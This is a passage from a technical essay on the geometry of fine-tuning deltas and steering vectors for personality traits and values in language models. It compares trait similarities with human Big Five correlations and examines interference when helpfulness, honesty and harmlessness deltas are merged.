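| Neuroticism | 1.09 | +0.72 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The predictions are all too high, as expected from a formula that includes no other noise, but they put the traits in nearly the right order. The signs are also plausible, because training on dialogues modelled on Facebook posts could well make a polite assistant less agreeable and more neurotic, whichever pole of a trait the examples show.

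However, the ceiling on Llama's already high openness and agreeableness scores could produce the same pattern. Subtracting deltas helps distinguish the explanations because it should reverse the effect of the common part. Averaged over the two poles, subtraction did this for extraversion and neuroticism, lowering them by 0.75 and 1.05. But it also lowered openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, which should have risen. The common part is therefore a reasonable explanation for extraversion and neuroticism, but the ceiling or the disclaimers about being an AI seem more likely to explain the other three traits.

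### Subtracting what the deltas share

If the common part distorts the similarities, the obvious remedy is to remove it before comparing traits. One way is to subtract the low-pole delta from the high-pole delta. Suppose the two are exact opposites apart from the common part, so that one is s + t and the other s − t. Their cosine similarity is

cos = (‖s‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖t‖²)

If s accounts for 65% of the squared length and t for 35%, the cosine similarity is +0.30. Two perfectly opposite traits can therefore produce the kind of value that Sun and colleagues report. Subtracting the low delta from the high delta cancels s and leaves 2t.

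The other way is to subtract the average of all the deltas from each one. Here is what both methods do to four deltas built in this way, for extraversion (E) and agreeableness (A), with perpendicular trait parts:

| Pair | Raw | Average subtracted | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High E, low E | 0.30 | −1 | – |
| High A, low A | 0.30 | −1 | – |
| High E, high A | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| High E, low A | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

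The raw cosine similarity between the extraversion and agreeableness deltas is much higher than it should be for two unrelated traits, and the extraversion delta is just as similar to the delta for its opposite. Once the component the deltas share is removed, the extraversion and agreeableness deltas are unrelated, and the deltas for extraversion and its opposite point in opposite directions.

Subtracting the average also forces the remainders to add up to zero, so they point away from one another on average. For n deltas with remainders of equal length, the average similarity is exactly −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five deltas and about −0.11 for ten. A slightly negative similarity after subtraction is therefore not evidence that two traits conflict.

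*The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, an experiment from the same project as the Qwen3.5-4B adapters, gives real figures for 100 adjectives such as "talkative" and "shy":

| Pair of adapters | Raw | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Same Big Five trait, same pole | 0.450 | 0.375 |
| Same Big Five trait, opposite poles | −0.209 | −0.343 |
| Different Big Five traits | 0.095 | −0.014 |

Before the common part is subtracted, adapters for different traits look slightly alike and opposites look only mildly opposed. Afterwards, different traits are close to perpendicular, and the similarities for same and opposite poles are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. The ranking of pairs changes much less than the values. For the 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, *Geometry* reports a correlation of 0.956 between the raw and corrected similarities. If every delta contains the same amount of the common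 part, subtracting it lowers all the similarities together. The order changes only where some deltas contain more of it than others.

### Where the common part comes from

The Qwen3.5-4B project trained its adapters in two stages, which makes it possible to see what kind of training creates a common part. In the first, the model learned to prefer a reply that shows a trait over a reply that shows the opposite. In the second, it learned to imitate transcripts of itself reflecting and talking in character. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* gives these figures for the adapters from each stage:

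| | Preference pairs | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length along one common direction | 8% | 15% |
| Similarity of opposite poles | −0.08 | +0.12 |

Training by imitation made the deltas for opposite traits similar, as in the matrix by Sun and colleagues, who also trained by imitation. The researchers then added only the common direction from the imitation stage to the base model. Replies that had begun "Here are a few options for the message" became ones such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now", and the share of first-person answers in character rose from 0 to 46%. Mixing the same adapters with balanced positive and negative signs had no such effect.

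*Persona Cartography* reports a result that supports this account. When the same teacher model wrote both replies in each pair, the adapters for opposite poles ended up on opposite sides of the base model. This pattern was missing when Llama wrote the rejected replies, probably because every preferred reply then differed from the rejected one in the teacher's general style as well as in the trait, so all the adapters learned that style.

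Two sets of control adapters show that similarity depends on the training data and not just the training procedure. When the Qwen3.5-4B researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each trait's pairs, the adapters no longer grouped by trait. When they left the data intact but attached the wrong trait names, the adapters grouped by their data regardless of the names. With the common part removed, similarities between adapters also correlated at 0.70 with similarities between the unmodified model's activations when it was prompted to show each trait. The corrected cosine therefore captures something about traits, at least as the training texts portray them.

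Removing the common part from the deltas themselves, and not just from the comparison, is riskier. In *Persona Cartography*, the researchers looked for the main directions of variation among their ten adapters and the base model. The tenth direction separated the base model from all the adapters. The researchers shifted the adapters along it, hoping to make them cleaner, but the adapters lost their traits. The direction may not have been the common part, since for any ten independent deltas there is some direction along which all ten sit at the same distance from the base model. Alternatively, the traits may depend on what the adapters share, because a model that keeps saying it has no feelings is unlikely to seem warm or anxious.

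A compromise would be to add the common part once, however many traits the merge contains. With φ̄ as the average delta,

θ_new = θ_base + φ̄ + Σ α_i(φ_i − φ̄)

This would keep the conversational style at about the level of one fine-tuned model while the developer adjusts the traits. Sun and colleagues did not try it, but they suggest that future work build perpendicular deltas. That would lower the similarities, as DARE does by adding noise, but the deltas can still interact through the second-order term.

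### Two claims that traits separate in the weights

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question behind *Persona Cartography*, which was then unpublished. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. It trained deltas for five styles (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3. It reported that deltas for different styles had little similarity, while deltas for the same style from separate runs were more similar.

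David Africa, who co-wrote the human paper, reviewed the result as a conference submission and rejected it with a score of 2 out of 6. Africa objected that the agent had compared its deltas only with random directions, and said it should also have fine-tuned a model on general instructions with no particular style. The delta from that model would contain whatever any fine-tuning adds. The similarity between two style deltas would be evidence about style only if it differed from the level that any fine-tuning produces, rather than from zero. Africa also found that the five styles looked hand-picked and that the results did not extend to ten.

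Africa had already answered the same question in another way, and so was not a neutral judge. But the agent made much the same criticism in its own final review, calling its styles "near-orthogonal-by-choice". Formality and verbosity are also easier to tell apart than extraversion and agreeableness. Comparing repeated runs was a good idea, but this experiment is weak evidence that personality traits are distinct in the weights.

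Hussain, Italiya and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about the Big Five in *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives*. To detect personality in life-story interviews, they trained fifteen LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, one each for the high, middle and low third of people on each trait. Each adapter was trained to fill in missing words in its group's interviews. When they reduced the adapters' weights to two dimensions and plotted them, the fifteen points were well separated. Low neuroticism was near high openness, and high agreeableness was near middling neuroticism. They interpret this closeness as a sign that those traits tend to occur together.

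The plot supports little of this. Hussain and colleagues used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average first, so a large part common to all the adapters would not show. Fifteen adapters with different random starting points would also look separate even if they had all learned the same thing, and the study did not train any trait twice to rule this out. Shared training data is also a simpler explanation for why some points are close together. Each interview falls into the low, middle or high third on each of the five traits, so the adapters for low neuroticism and high openness learned partly from the same interviews, while those for high and low neuroticism had none in common.

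## Whether similarities between deltas match human trait correlations

Subtracting the common part makes the similarities between deltas easier to interpret, but doesn't show how similar the deltas should be. Perpendicular deltas would suit a developer who wants five independent controls. But in people, the traits are correlated. Agreeable people tend to be a little more conscientious than average, and anxious people a little less outgoing. A model that learned about personality from human writing might have picked up these correlations, and its deltas might reproduce them. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of trait deltas with human correlations, although a brief search could have missed one. The nearest evidence comes from steering vectors and from models' questionnaire scores.

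### How the Big Five correlate in people

Papers on language models sometimes treat the five traits as independent. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), for example, calls them "empirically orthogonal constructs". The idea may come partly from the statistics used to check the questionnaires. *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain*, a study of about 386,000 people, recovered five components from the Big Five Inventory with a varimax rotation, a method that forces the components to be uncorrelated. A person's trait scores, however, are simple averages of their answers, and these can be correlated.

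In *The General Factor of Personality* (2010), van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker combined 212 sets of Big Five correlations from 144,117 people. They also corrected the averages for unreliable questionnaires and for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores, as Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) explain in *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*. The correlations below come from a single sample, which answered the 44-item inventory in Chinese for *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*:

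| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.27 | | |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | |
| Neuroticism | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.42 |

Neuroticism correlates negatively with the other four traits, which all correlate positively with one another.

In 1997 the psychologist John Digman proposed two broader factors behind the five traits. One, now often called Stability, combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism. The other, Plasticity, combines extraversion and openness. The Chinese correlations fit this loosely. With neuroticism reversed, so that a high score means calm, correlations average 0.40 between traits in the same factor and 0.27 between traits in different factors. However, the strongest correlation is between extraversion and neuroticism, which belong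 to different factors.

Van der Linden and colleagues found support for both factors and for a single general factor above them. People high on the general factor are more open, diligent, sociable, kind and calm. Because these traits are all desirable, researchers have long disputed whether the factor is part of personality or a product of flattering self-description. People who tick the favourable answer throughout a questionnaire will produce the same correlations.

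The best evidence that the factor is real comes from studies that don't rely only on self-ratings. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the factor was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance. Dunkel and colleagues used records of 157 people whom observers had rated from childhood into early adulthood on ego-resiliency, the ability to adjust one's self-control to the situation. Dunkel and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.85 between those ratings and the general factor in the people's self-reports as young adults. In *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) test another proposal, that the factor measures social effectiveness.

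On the other side, the blog Replication Index describes a model that keeps Digman's two factors but adds a "halo" factor for positive illusions about oneself. In data from students and their parents, the halo in people's self-ratings was not significantly related to the part of their well-being that all three family members agreed on. If the halo reflected a real advantage in personality, relatives should notice some of its benefits. Both sides could be partly right, since observers' ratings can support a real general factor even if people rate themselves too favorably.

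The human figures also depend on the questionnaire and the sample. In the Chinese study, the average size of the correlations was 0.33 with all 44 items, 0.18 when the researchers rescored the same answers using only ten of the items, and 0.10 on a separate ten-item form. Short scales are noisier, which weakens correlations. In a twin study, *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, agreeableness had a loading (its correlation with the general factor) of only 0.25, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for conscientiousness, openness and extraversion. In the Chinese sample, agreeableness correlated with the other traits about as strongly as conscientiousness did. A model could therefore match one human sample better than another only because of differences between the questionnaires or samples.

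### What would count as a match

Three results together would make a convincing match with human trait correlations. The high-neuroticism delta should have a negative similarity with the high-pole deltas of the other four traits. Opposite poles of one trait should have strongly negative similarities, because a person who scores high on extraversion cannot also score low on it. Ranking the ten pairs of traits by delta similarity should give roughly the same order as ranking them by correlation in people. For example, extraversion and openness should be more similar than conscientiousness and openness.

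Sun and colleagues report raw similarities that are all above 0.3. These fail the first two tests, but the shared component could be why. The third test is more suitable for raw similarities, because the shared component should affect their order less than their size. Sun and colleagues did not compare the order with human data.

Cosines compare changes to weights or directions in the activations, whereas a human correlation describes how scores vary together across a population. A correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness doesn't imply that making one person more agreeable would also make that person more conscientious, but adding a delta to a model is an intervention of this kind.

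To get a comparable correlation from models, one could build a population of them. Suppose a developer makes many merges of an agreeableness delta and a conscientiousness delta, choosing each coefficient at random and independently. Let each delta raise its own trait by 1 and the other by c:

agreeableness = α_A + cα_C, conscientiousness = α_C + cα_A

If both coefficients vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is

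r = 2c / (1 + c²)

A cross-trait effect of c = 0.19 produces a correlation of 0.37, the value found in the Chinese sample, and c = 0.5 produces 0.80. The formula uses cross-trait effects and doesn't include the cosine between the deltas, so two perpendicular deltas could produce either correlation.

By this standard, traits in some steered models are much more strongly correlated than in people. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering Llama on openness moved extraversion about as much as openness. Even if steering on extraversion had no effect on openness, random combinations of the two vectors would give a correlation of about 0.71 between the traits, compared with 0.41 in the Chinese sample.

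Similar activations are also a weak guide to similar behaviour. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three language models about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician, and recorded the activations and the answers to 150 questions about behaviour. They then compared a persona with one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently, and checked which had the closer activations. Cosine similarity picked the similar persona 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were meant to be easy cases, with the dissimilar persona at least three times as far away in behaviour as the similar one. A distance measure that follows the curved shape of the data did better, at 64% to 68%.

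### Why ten pairs are too few

Five traits make only ten pairs. With ten independent data points, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate match of 0.5 would be indistinguishable from chance. Counting the high and low poles of each trait separately gives 45 pairs but adds almost no new information about humans, because a low score on a trait is a high score reversed.

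The ten pairs are not independent either. Each trait appears in four of them, so one unusual trait can create a pattern across all four. A better test is to shuffle the trait names in either the delta similarities or the human correlations, and count how often a random labelling matches at least as well as the true one. But five names have only 5! = 120 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

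Neuroticism makes this worse. Suppose each trait vector consists of a common good-to-bad direction g and a part of its own:

v_i = λ_i g + u_i

If all the vectors have length 1 and the parts u_i are perpendicular to g and to one another, the cosine between traits i and j is λ_iλ_j. If λ is negative for neuroticism and positive for the other four traits, all ten signs match the human pattern, even though the model has learned nothing about how particular traits go together. The signs stay the same in the 24 of 120 possible labellings that leave neuroticism in place, so a match that consists only of neuroticism having the opposite sign to the other four traits would occur by chance one time in five.

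Narrower traits would give a stronger test. The 100 adjectives used for adapters on Qwen2.5-3B make 4,950 pairs. For each pair, researchers could compare the similarity between the two adapters with the correlation between people's self-ratings on the same two adjectives. Many pairs would still share an adjective, but a permutation test could shuffle the adjective names in far more ways.

### Steering vectors in four models

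The most complete set of trait similarities comes from activations. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, made a steering vector for each trait from 200 pairs of high-trait and low-trait examples, and repeated this in four models. They averaged the similarities over a range of layers:

| Pair | People (Chinese sample) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
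| Openness, conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Openness, extraversion | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Openness, agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Openness, neuroticism | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
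| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.47 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | −0.42 | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.29 |

At first sight the match is excellent. Of the 40 model values, 39 have the same sign as the human correlation, and the exception is practically zero. *Persona Non Grata* does not make this comparison with people, but one can calculate it from the table. The second column of results below repeats the calculation with neuroticism reversed, which makes nearly all the values positive, so that only the finer differences between pairs count. The last two columns average the similarities within and across Digman's two factors, also with neuroticism reversed:

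| | Correlation with people | Correlation, neuroticism reversed | Average within factors | Average across factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.93 | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| People | – | – | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Almost all of the match comes from neuroticism opposing the other traits. Apart from that, the order of the trait pairs in the models has no clear relation to their order in this human sample, and Digman's two factors are barely visible. Another sample would give somewhat different numbers, but the signs would still dominate the simple correlation.

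Shuffling the trait names gives a similar result. Llama's correlation of 0.87 is far above 0.63, but eight of the 120 labellings, including the correct one, match the human correlations at least as well, giving a p-value of about 0.07.

The similarities between trait vectors match much more closely from model to model than they match human trait correlations. *Persona Non Grata* reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 between the models' sets of similarities. Neuroticism raises these correlations too, but they are still between 0.49 and 0.90 with neuroticism reversed, so the models share a finer pattern. Llama and the larger Qwen agree best, although different companies trained them. In all four models, openness is closer to agreeableness than it is in people, and agreeableness is less opposed to neuroticism. Similar training text could explain this, but so could the procedure, if the researchers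 used the same examples to make the vectors in every model.

The procedure affects the similarities. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports a similarity of −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism in Llama-3-8B. The value is −0.07 for the closely related Llama in the table, and the human correlation is −0.42. The earlier study built its directions from 5,000 dialogues per pole and gave more weight to the layers that best separated the poles. In *Persona Non Grata*, the average similarity in Llama also fell by 0.11 from the early layers to the late ones, so the choice of layers can change the result.

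### PERSONA's ten vectors

*PERSONA* made a separate steering vector for each pole and found strongly negative similarities between opposite poles, unlike in the weight deltas by Sun and colleagues. It made each vector by contrasting answers prompted to show a trait with answers prompted to suppress it, so most of any shared component should cancel.

The paper singles out a few high similarities between different traits. These can be checked against the signs in the Chinese sample:

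| Pair | Similarity | Human correlation it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, Dependable | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Calm, Careless | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| Nervous, Careless | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Outgoing, Careless | 0.64 | −0.27 |

The first three similarities have the same sign as the human correlations, but they all concern neuroticism and conscientiousness, so they count as one match. The fourth has the wrong sign. Outgoing people in the Chinese sample are slightly more conscientious than others, yet the Outgoing vector points in much the same direction as the Careless one. *PERSONA* attributes this to a stereotype in the training text that links outgoing people with impulsiveness and inattention to detail.

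The stereotype does not appear in *Persona Non Grata*, where extraversion and conscientiousness have a positive similarity in all four models, as they do in people. This suggests that the stereotype is not a fixed part of what language models learn. The prompts behind *PERSONA*'s vectors may have drawn it out. *PERSONA*'s definition of Careless includes being "spontaneous" and "comfortable with improvisation", and a model could easily show those qualities by writing a lively, sociable reply.

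### Scores after training on human text

The evidence closest to weight deltas comes from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama models on their BIG5-CHAT dialogues using LoRA adapters. They gave the models the IPIP-NEO, a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, and compared the correlations between trait scores with those in human data. The fine-tuned models' correlations were closer to the human ones than those of prompted models, especially for models trained only to imitate the dialogues.

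This result concerns questionnaire scores, so it does not show that similarities between the adapters' weights match the human correlations. The scores reflect the prompt as well as the change in weights, because Li and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned models in the format of their training data, with the name and level of the trait in the instructions.

Their data could produce human-like correlations because the models that shaped the dialogues were trained on Facebook posts by people labelled high or low on one trait. If the scores follow a bell curve and were split at the average, the high and low agreeableness groups differ by 1.6 standard deviations in agreeableness. If agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.37, the groups also differ by 0.37 × 1.6, or about 0.6 standard deviations, in conscientiousness. A model that imitates the high-agreeableness group will therefore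 also learn some conscientious writing.

Li and colleagues ran a classifier on the posts written by these models, and it identified the intended trait level 80% of the time on average. They do not report how often the other four traits also changed. Matching the writers of the training text on those four traits before training would show how much of the human pattern comes from how those writers were selected. It would also help developers who want independent controls make deltas that change the other traits less.

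### Several explanations for a partial match

A model could also learn human trait correlations from its original training. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) extracted the main dimensions of variation in the probabilities a model gave to trait adjectives. The first five accounted for 74% of the variance, and each corresponded to one of the Big Five traits. The model had evidently learned which adjectives belong together, such as "energetic" and the opposite of "reserved". But the method, singular value decomposition, makes its dimensions perpendicular, so this result cannot show whether the model also learned how the five traits correlate.

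Similarities between deltas could reflect real correlations between traits in people or stereotypes about them, and the two are hard to separate because the model learns both from text. They would produce different similarities only where a stereotype is wrong, as the belief that outgoing people tend to be careless may be. A useful test would therefore focus on such trait pairs instead of averaging over all ten.

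A good-to-bad dimension is the simplest explanation of the signs, and some evidence suggests that a dimension like it is dominant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made activation vectors for 240 traits in three large models and looked for the main direction in which they varied. Traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. This direction looks like both a scale from good to bad and Digman's Stability factor.

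Lu and colleagues interpret the direction as likeness to the Assistant, the helpful character that chatbots learn to play. In support of this, the traits least like Gemma's default Assistant included "poetic" and "romantic", which are not faults in a person. But the direction may not come entirely from chatbot training. When the researchers ran a similar analysis of character roles in Gemma's base version, which had not yet learned to play the Assistant, the main directions were nearly identical to those in the chat version. However, the chat version had written the text used in that test.

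Human trait correlations have the same ambiguity. If much of the correlation between people's traits comes from flattering self-description, a model could match the human data just by treating openness, diligence, sociability, kindness and calm as desirable. Correlations between different observers' ratings of the same people would be a better target, because one observer's habit of giving favourable answers cannot affect another's ratings.

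## What happens when value deltas are combined

A value ranks outcomes, whereas a personality trait mostly affects the manner of a reply. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, define an ethical stance as an ordering of principles, such as honesty above fairness, and write dilemmas in which each principle supports a different action. In one, a teenager discovers that a younger sibling has been lying about finishing homework. Honesty favours telling the parents, while fairness to a struggling child favours keeping the secret. Extraversion and agreeableness rarely force such a choice, because one sentence ("Come over tonight, I want to hear everything!") can be both sociable and kind.

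Two value deltas can therefore add perfectly and still leave the merged model without a good answer when the two values clash. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for such clashes in 10,000 opening requests to chatbots and found them in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

### Schwartz's circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people across cultures share ten basic values, which form a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone), which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so people who prize achievement tend to prize power too and give benevolence a lower priority. Later versions divide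 the same circle into 19 or 20 narrower values.

Suppose value deltas had the same structure. Give each value an angle θ, and let its delta have length 1 and point at that angle within some plane in the space of weights. Then

cos(φ_i, φ_j) = cos(θ_i − θ_j) and ‖φ_i + φ_j‖ = 2 cos((θ_i − θ_j)/2)

If the ten values are equally spaced (a simplification), each step round the circle is 36°:

| Achievement with | Angle | Predicted similarity | Length of the sum |
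|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 36° | 0.81 | 1.90 |
| Security | 72° | 0.31 | 1.62 |
| Conformity | 108° | −0.31 | 1.18 |
| Tradition | 144° | −0.81 | 0.62 |
| Benevolence | 180° | −1 | 0 |

If value deltas differed only in their position on the value circle, opposite values would cancel completely. Real deltas would also contain a part common to all of them and a part specific to each value. If the common part makes up a share c of the squared length and the circular part a share k, the cosine similarity between deltas i and j is c + k cos(θ_i − θ_j), where θ_i and θ_j are the values' angles on the circle. With c = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the similarity ranges from 0.74 for neighbours to 0.20 for opposites. The deltas could therefore fit the circle even if all their similarities were positive, as long as similarity fell steadily with distance around it.

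### Tests of the circle

Nobody seems to have published this test on weights, although the deltas needed for it exist. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a LoRA adapter for each of 19 values, and *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes separate adapters for ten. The adapters would need to share the same random starting point for their similarities to be comparable.

The circle is partly visible in activations. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for 20 values, subtracted the average vector from each, and compared the similarity of all 190 pairs with the cosines the circle predicts. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 for ordinary vectors made from differences in activations and 0.51 for a variant that first separates the activations into sparser features. In the instruction-tuned version,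 the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33.

Some of the match may come from the texts, because one argument can express several values and neighbouring values probably share more arguments. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single value label, the correlations fell but remained significant. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also found a circular arrangement of ten values in activations, but only in the component shared by the values a model expresses unprompted and those it expresses when instructed.

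Abootorabi and colleagues also tested a different kind of steering vector, optimised directly to make the model choose the desired answer. These vectors steered about as well, but their correlations with the circle were 0.12 or less. Value deltas might also lack the circular pattern, because fine-tuning optimises the model's output too. However, the preference-trained personality adapters for Qwen3.5-4B did follow the similarities between activations fairly closely.

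The vectors that matched the circle better also had more predictable side effects. Steering towards one value tended to raise the model's preference for neighbouring values and lower it for opposing ones, compared with the average effect. However, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards only one value at a time.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined two values at once, using either adapters or steering vectors. The rank correlation between the requested priorities and those expressed in the replies rose from 0.13 in the unmodified model to 0.38 with adapters and 0.34 with steering. They don't report how strongly each value was expressed when applied alone, so the loss from combining is unknown. They stopped at two because adding more steering vectors tended to weaken each one's effect and make the text less coherent. They also acknowledge that conflicting values may partly cancel each other out.

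### Merging helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

AI developers more often work with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Schwartz's circle gives little reason to expect the first two to clash, since his original survey lists "helpful" and "honest" as examples of the same value, benevolence.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the main comparison between merging models and mixing their training data. They sorted ten sets of preferred and rejected replies into five groups: one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one for helpfulness with honesty, and one for helpfulness with harmlessness. They then fine-tuned all the weights of a separate model on each group and merged the five models. They also trained single models on the combined data, either mixed in proportions set by rules of thumb or filtered to remove conflicting examples.

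Helpfulness in the tables below is an average over eight tests, mostly of maths, knowledge and coding. Honesty is the percentage of 500 answers without made-up content. Safety is the percentage of safe replies on a test of 1,817 prompts. Willingness comes from a test of needless refusals, and a higher score means fewer of them. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Willingness |
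|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Mixed data, rules of thumb | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 |
| Mixed data, filtered | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain addition | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| DARE | 59.6 | 57.0 | 91.9 | 38.8 |

And for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
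| Original model | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Mixed data, rules of thumb | 41.7 | 62.0 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| Mixed data, filtered | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain addition | 42.6 | 61.0 | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| TIES | 42.4 | 58.7 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| DARE | 42.6 | 61.1 | 83.8 | 71.0 |

Honesty scores fell the most. In Mistral, honesty fell below the original score with all thirteen merge methods that Yang and colleagues tried, while training on mixed data left it almost unchanged. TIES did particularly badly. Four of the methods come both with and without its sign election, and the version with it was less honest every time, in both models. With 500 answers, each score has a standard error of about two points, so a single difference is weak evidence. The same result in all eight comparisons is stronger evidence, although they aren't independent, because all the merges for a given model use the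 same five components.

Merging itself may not have caused the loss. The five Mistral specialists averaged about 59 on honesty before merging, and the one trained for helpfulness with harmlessness scored only 50.6. Plain addition scored 61.0, above that average. Training in stages led to a similar loss. When Yang and colleagues trained models for helpfulness with honesty and then for helpfulness with harmlessness, honesty fell by 3.8 points in Llama and 4.9 in Mistral.

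Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other, but their harmlessness score is the average of safety and willingness. Honesty training raised Mistral's safety from 78.1 to 84.0 but lowered its willingness from 74.7 to 60.8, so the average fell because the model became more cautious, not because it became more harmful. Harmlessness training lowered honesty by 3.2 points in Mistral and by 0.2 points, or about one answer in 500, in Llama.

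The same average affects their conclusion that merging can beat training on mixed data. Their merge method, RESM, improved Llama by an average of 15% across the three values, compared with 10% for the best data mixture. Most of that gain came from willingness, which rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while safety fell slightly. A developer who cares mainly about safe replies would prefer the mixture.

### Should value deltas resemble each other?

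Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, blame interference on statistical dependence between deltas. They trained a helpfulness delta for Llama-2-7B, then a harmlessness delta with an extra penalty for depending on the first. The penalty also covers non-linear dependence, which cosine similarity misses. They then merged the two, either with coefficients that sum to 1 or with each coefficient free to go up to 1. Each cell gives the helpfulness score followed by the harmlessness score, and the unmodified model scored −0.43 and −0.33:

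| Deltas | Coefficients sum to 1 | Each coefficient up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | −0.14 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.33 |
| Trained with the penalty | 1.56 / 0.52 | 1.66 / 0.61 |

Larger coefficients helped the ordinary deltas, so dilution was part of their problem. But the penalised deltas did better at reduced strength than the ordinary ones with larger coefficients, even though the two kinds performed about equally alone. This is good evidence that training can make value deltas easier to combine. It is less clear that lower dependence is the reason, because making the penalty fifty times stronger improved the results only slightly.

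*VC-Soup* (2026) reports the reverse pattern. Its "value-consistent" deltas are closer together and have higher cosine similarities than ordinary value deltas, and they merge with less interference. Both results are possible because cosine similarity alone doesn't determine interference. Similar deltas may also merge easily because each already contains much the same compromise between the values. That would leave less conflict to resolve, but also less room to adjust one value without the other.

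### One request on which honesty and harmlessness disagree

Most of these scores come from separate tests for each value, so they don't show what a merged model does when two values clash in one request. HoneSet comes closer because its 930 questions target the tension between honesty and helpfulness. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses it to test a system of separate experts.

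Suppose a user writes that their father has died of an infection, that the family waited a week before calling a doctor, and asks, "Would he have lived if we'd gone sooner?" The honesty-trained model tends to begin its reply with "Probably", and the harmlessness-trained model with "Nobody" (as in "Nobody can know that"). The base model is equally likely to use either word. To keep the arithmetic simple, let one weight decide between them, so that raising it by 0.01 adds 1 to the logit of "Probably" relative to "Nobody". Harmlessness training lowers this weight by 0.03. The table gives the odds for two versions of the honesty delta, the second from a longer training run:

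| | Honesty raises the weight by 0.02 | Honesty raises the weight by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty delta alone | 7 to 1 for "Probably" | 55 to 1 for "Probably" |
| Harmlessness delta alone | 20 to 1 for "Nobody" | 20 to 1 for "Nobody" |
| Plain addition | 2.7 to 1 for "Nobody" | 2.7 to 1 for "Probably" |
| TIES | 20 to 1 for "Nobody" | 55 to 1 for "Probably" |

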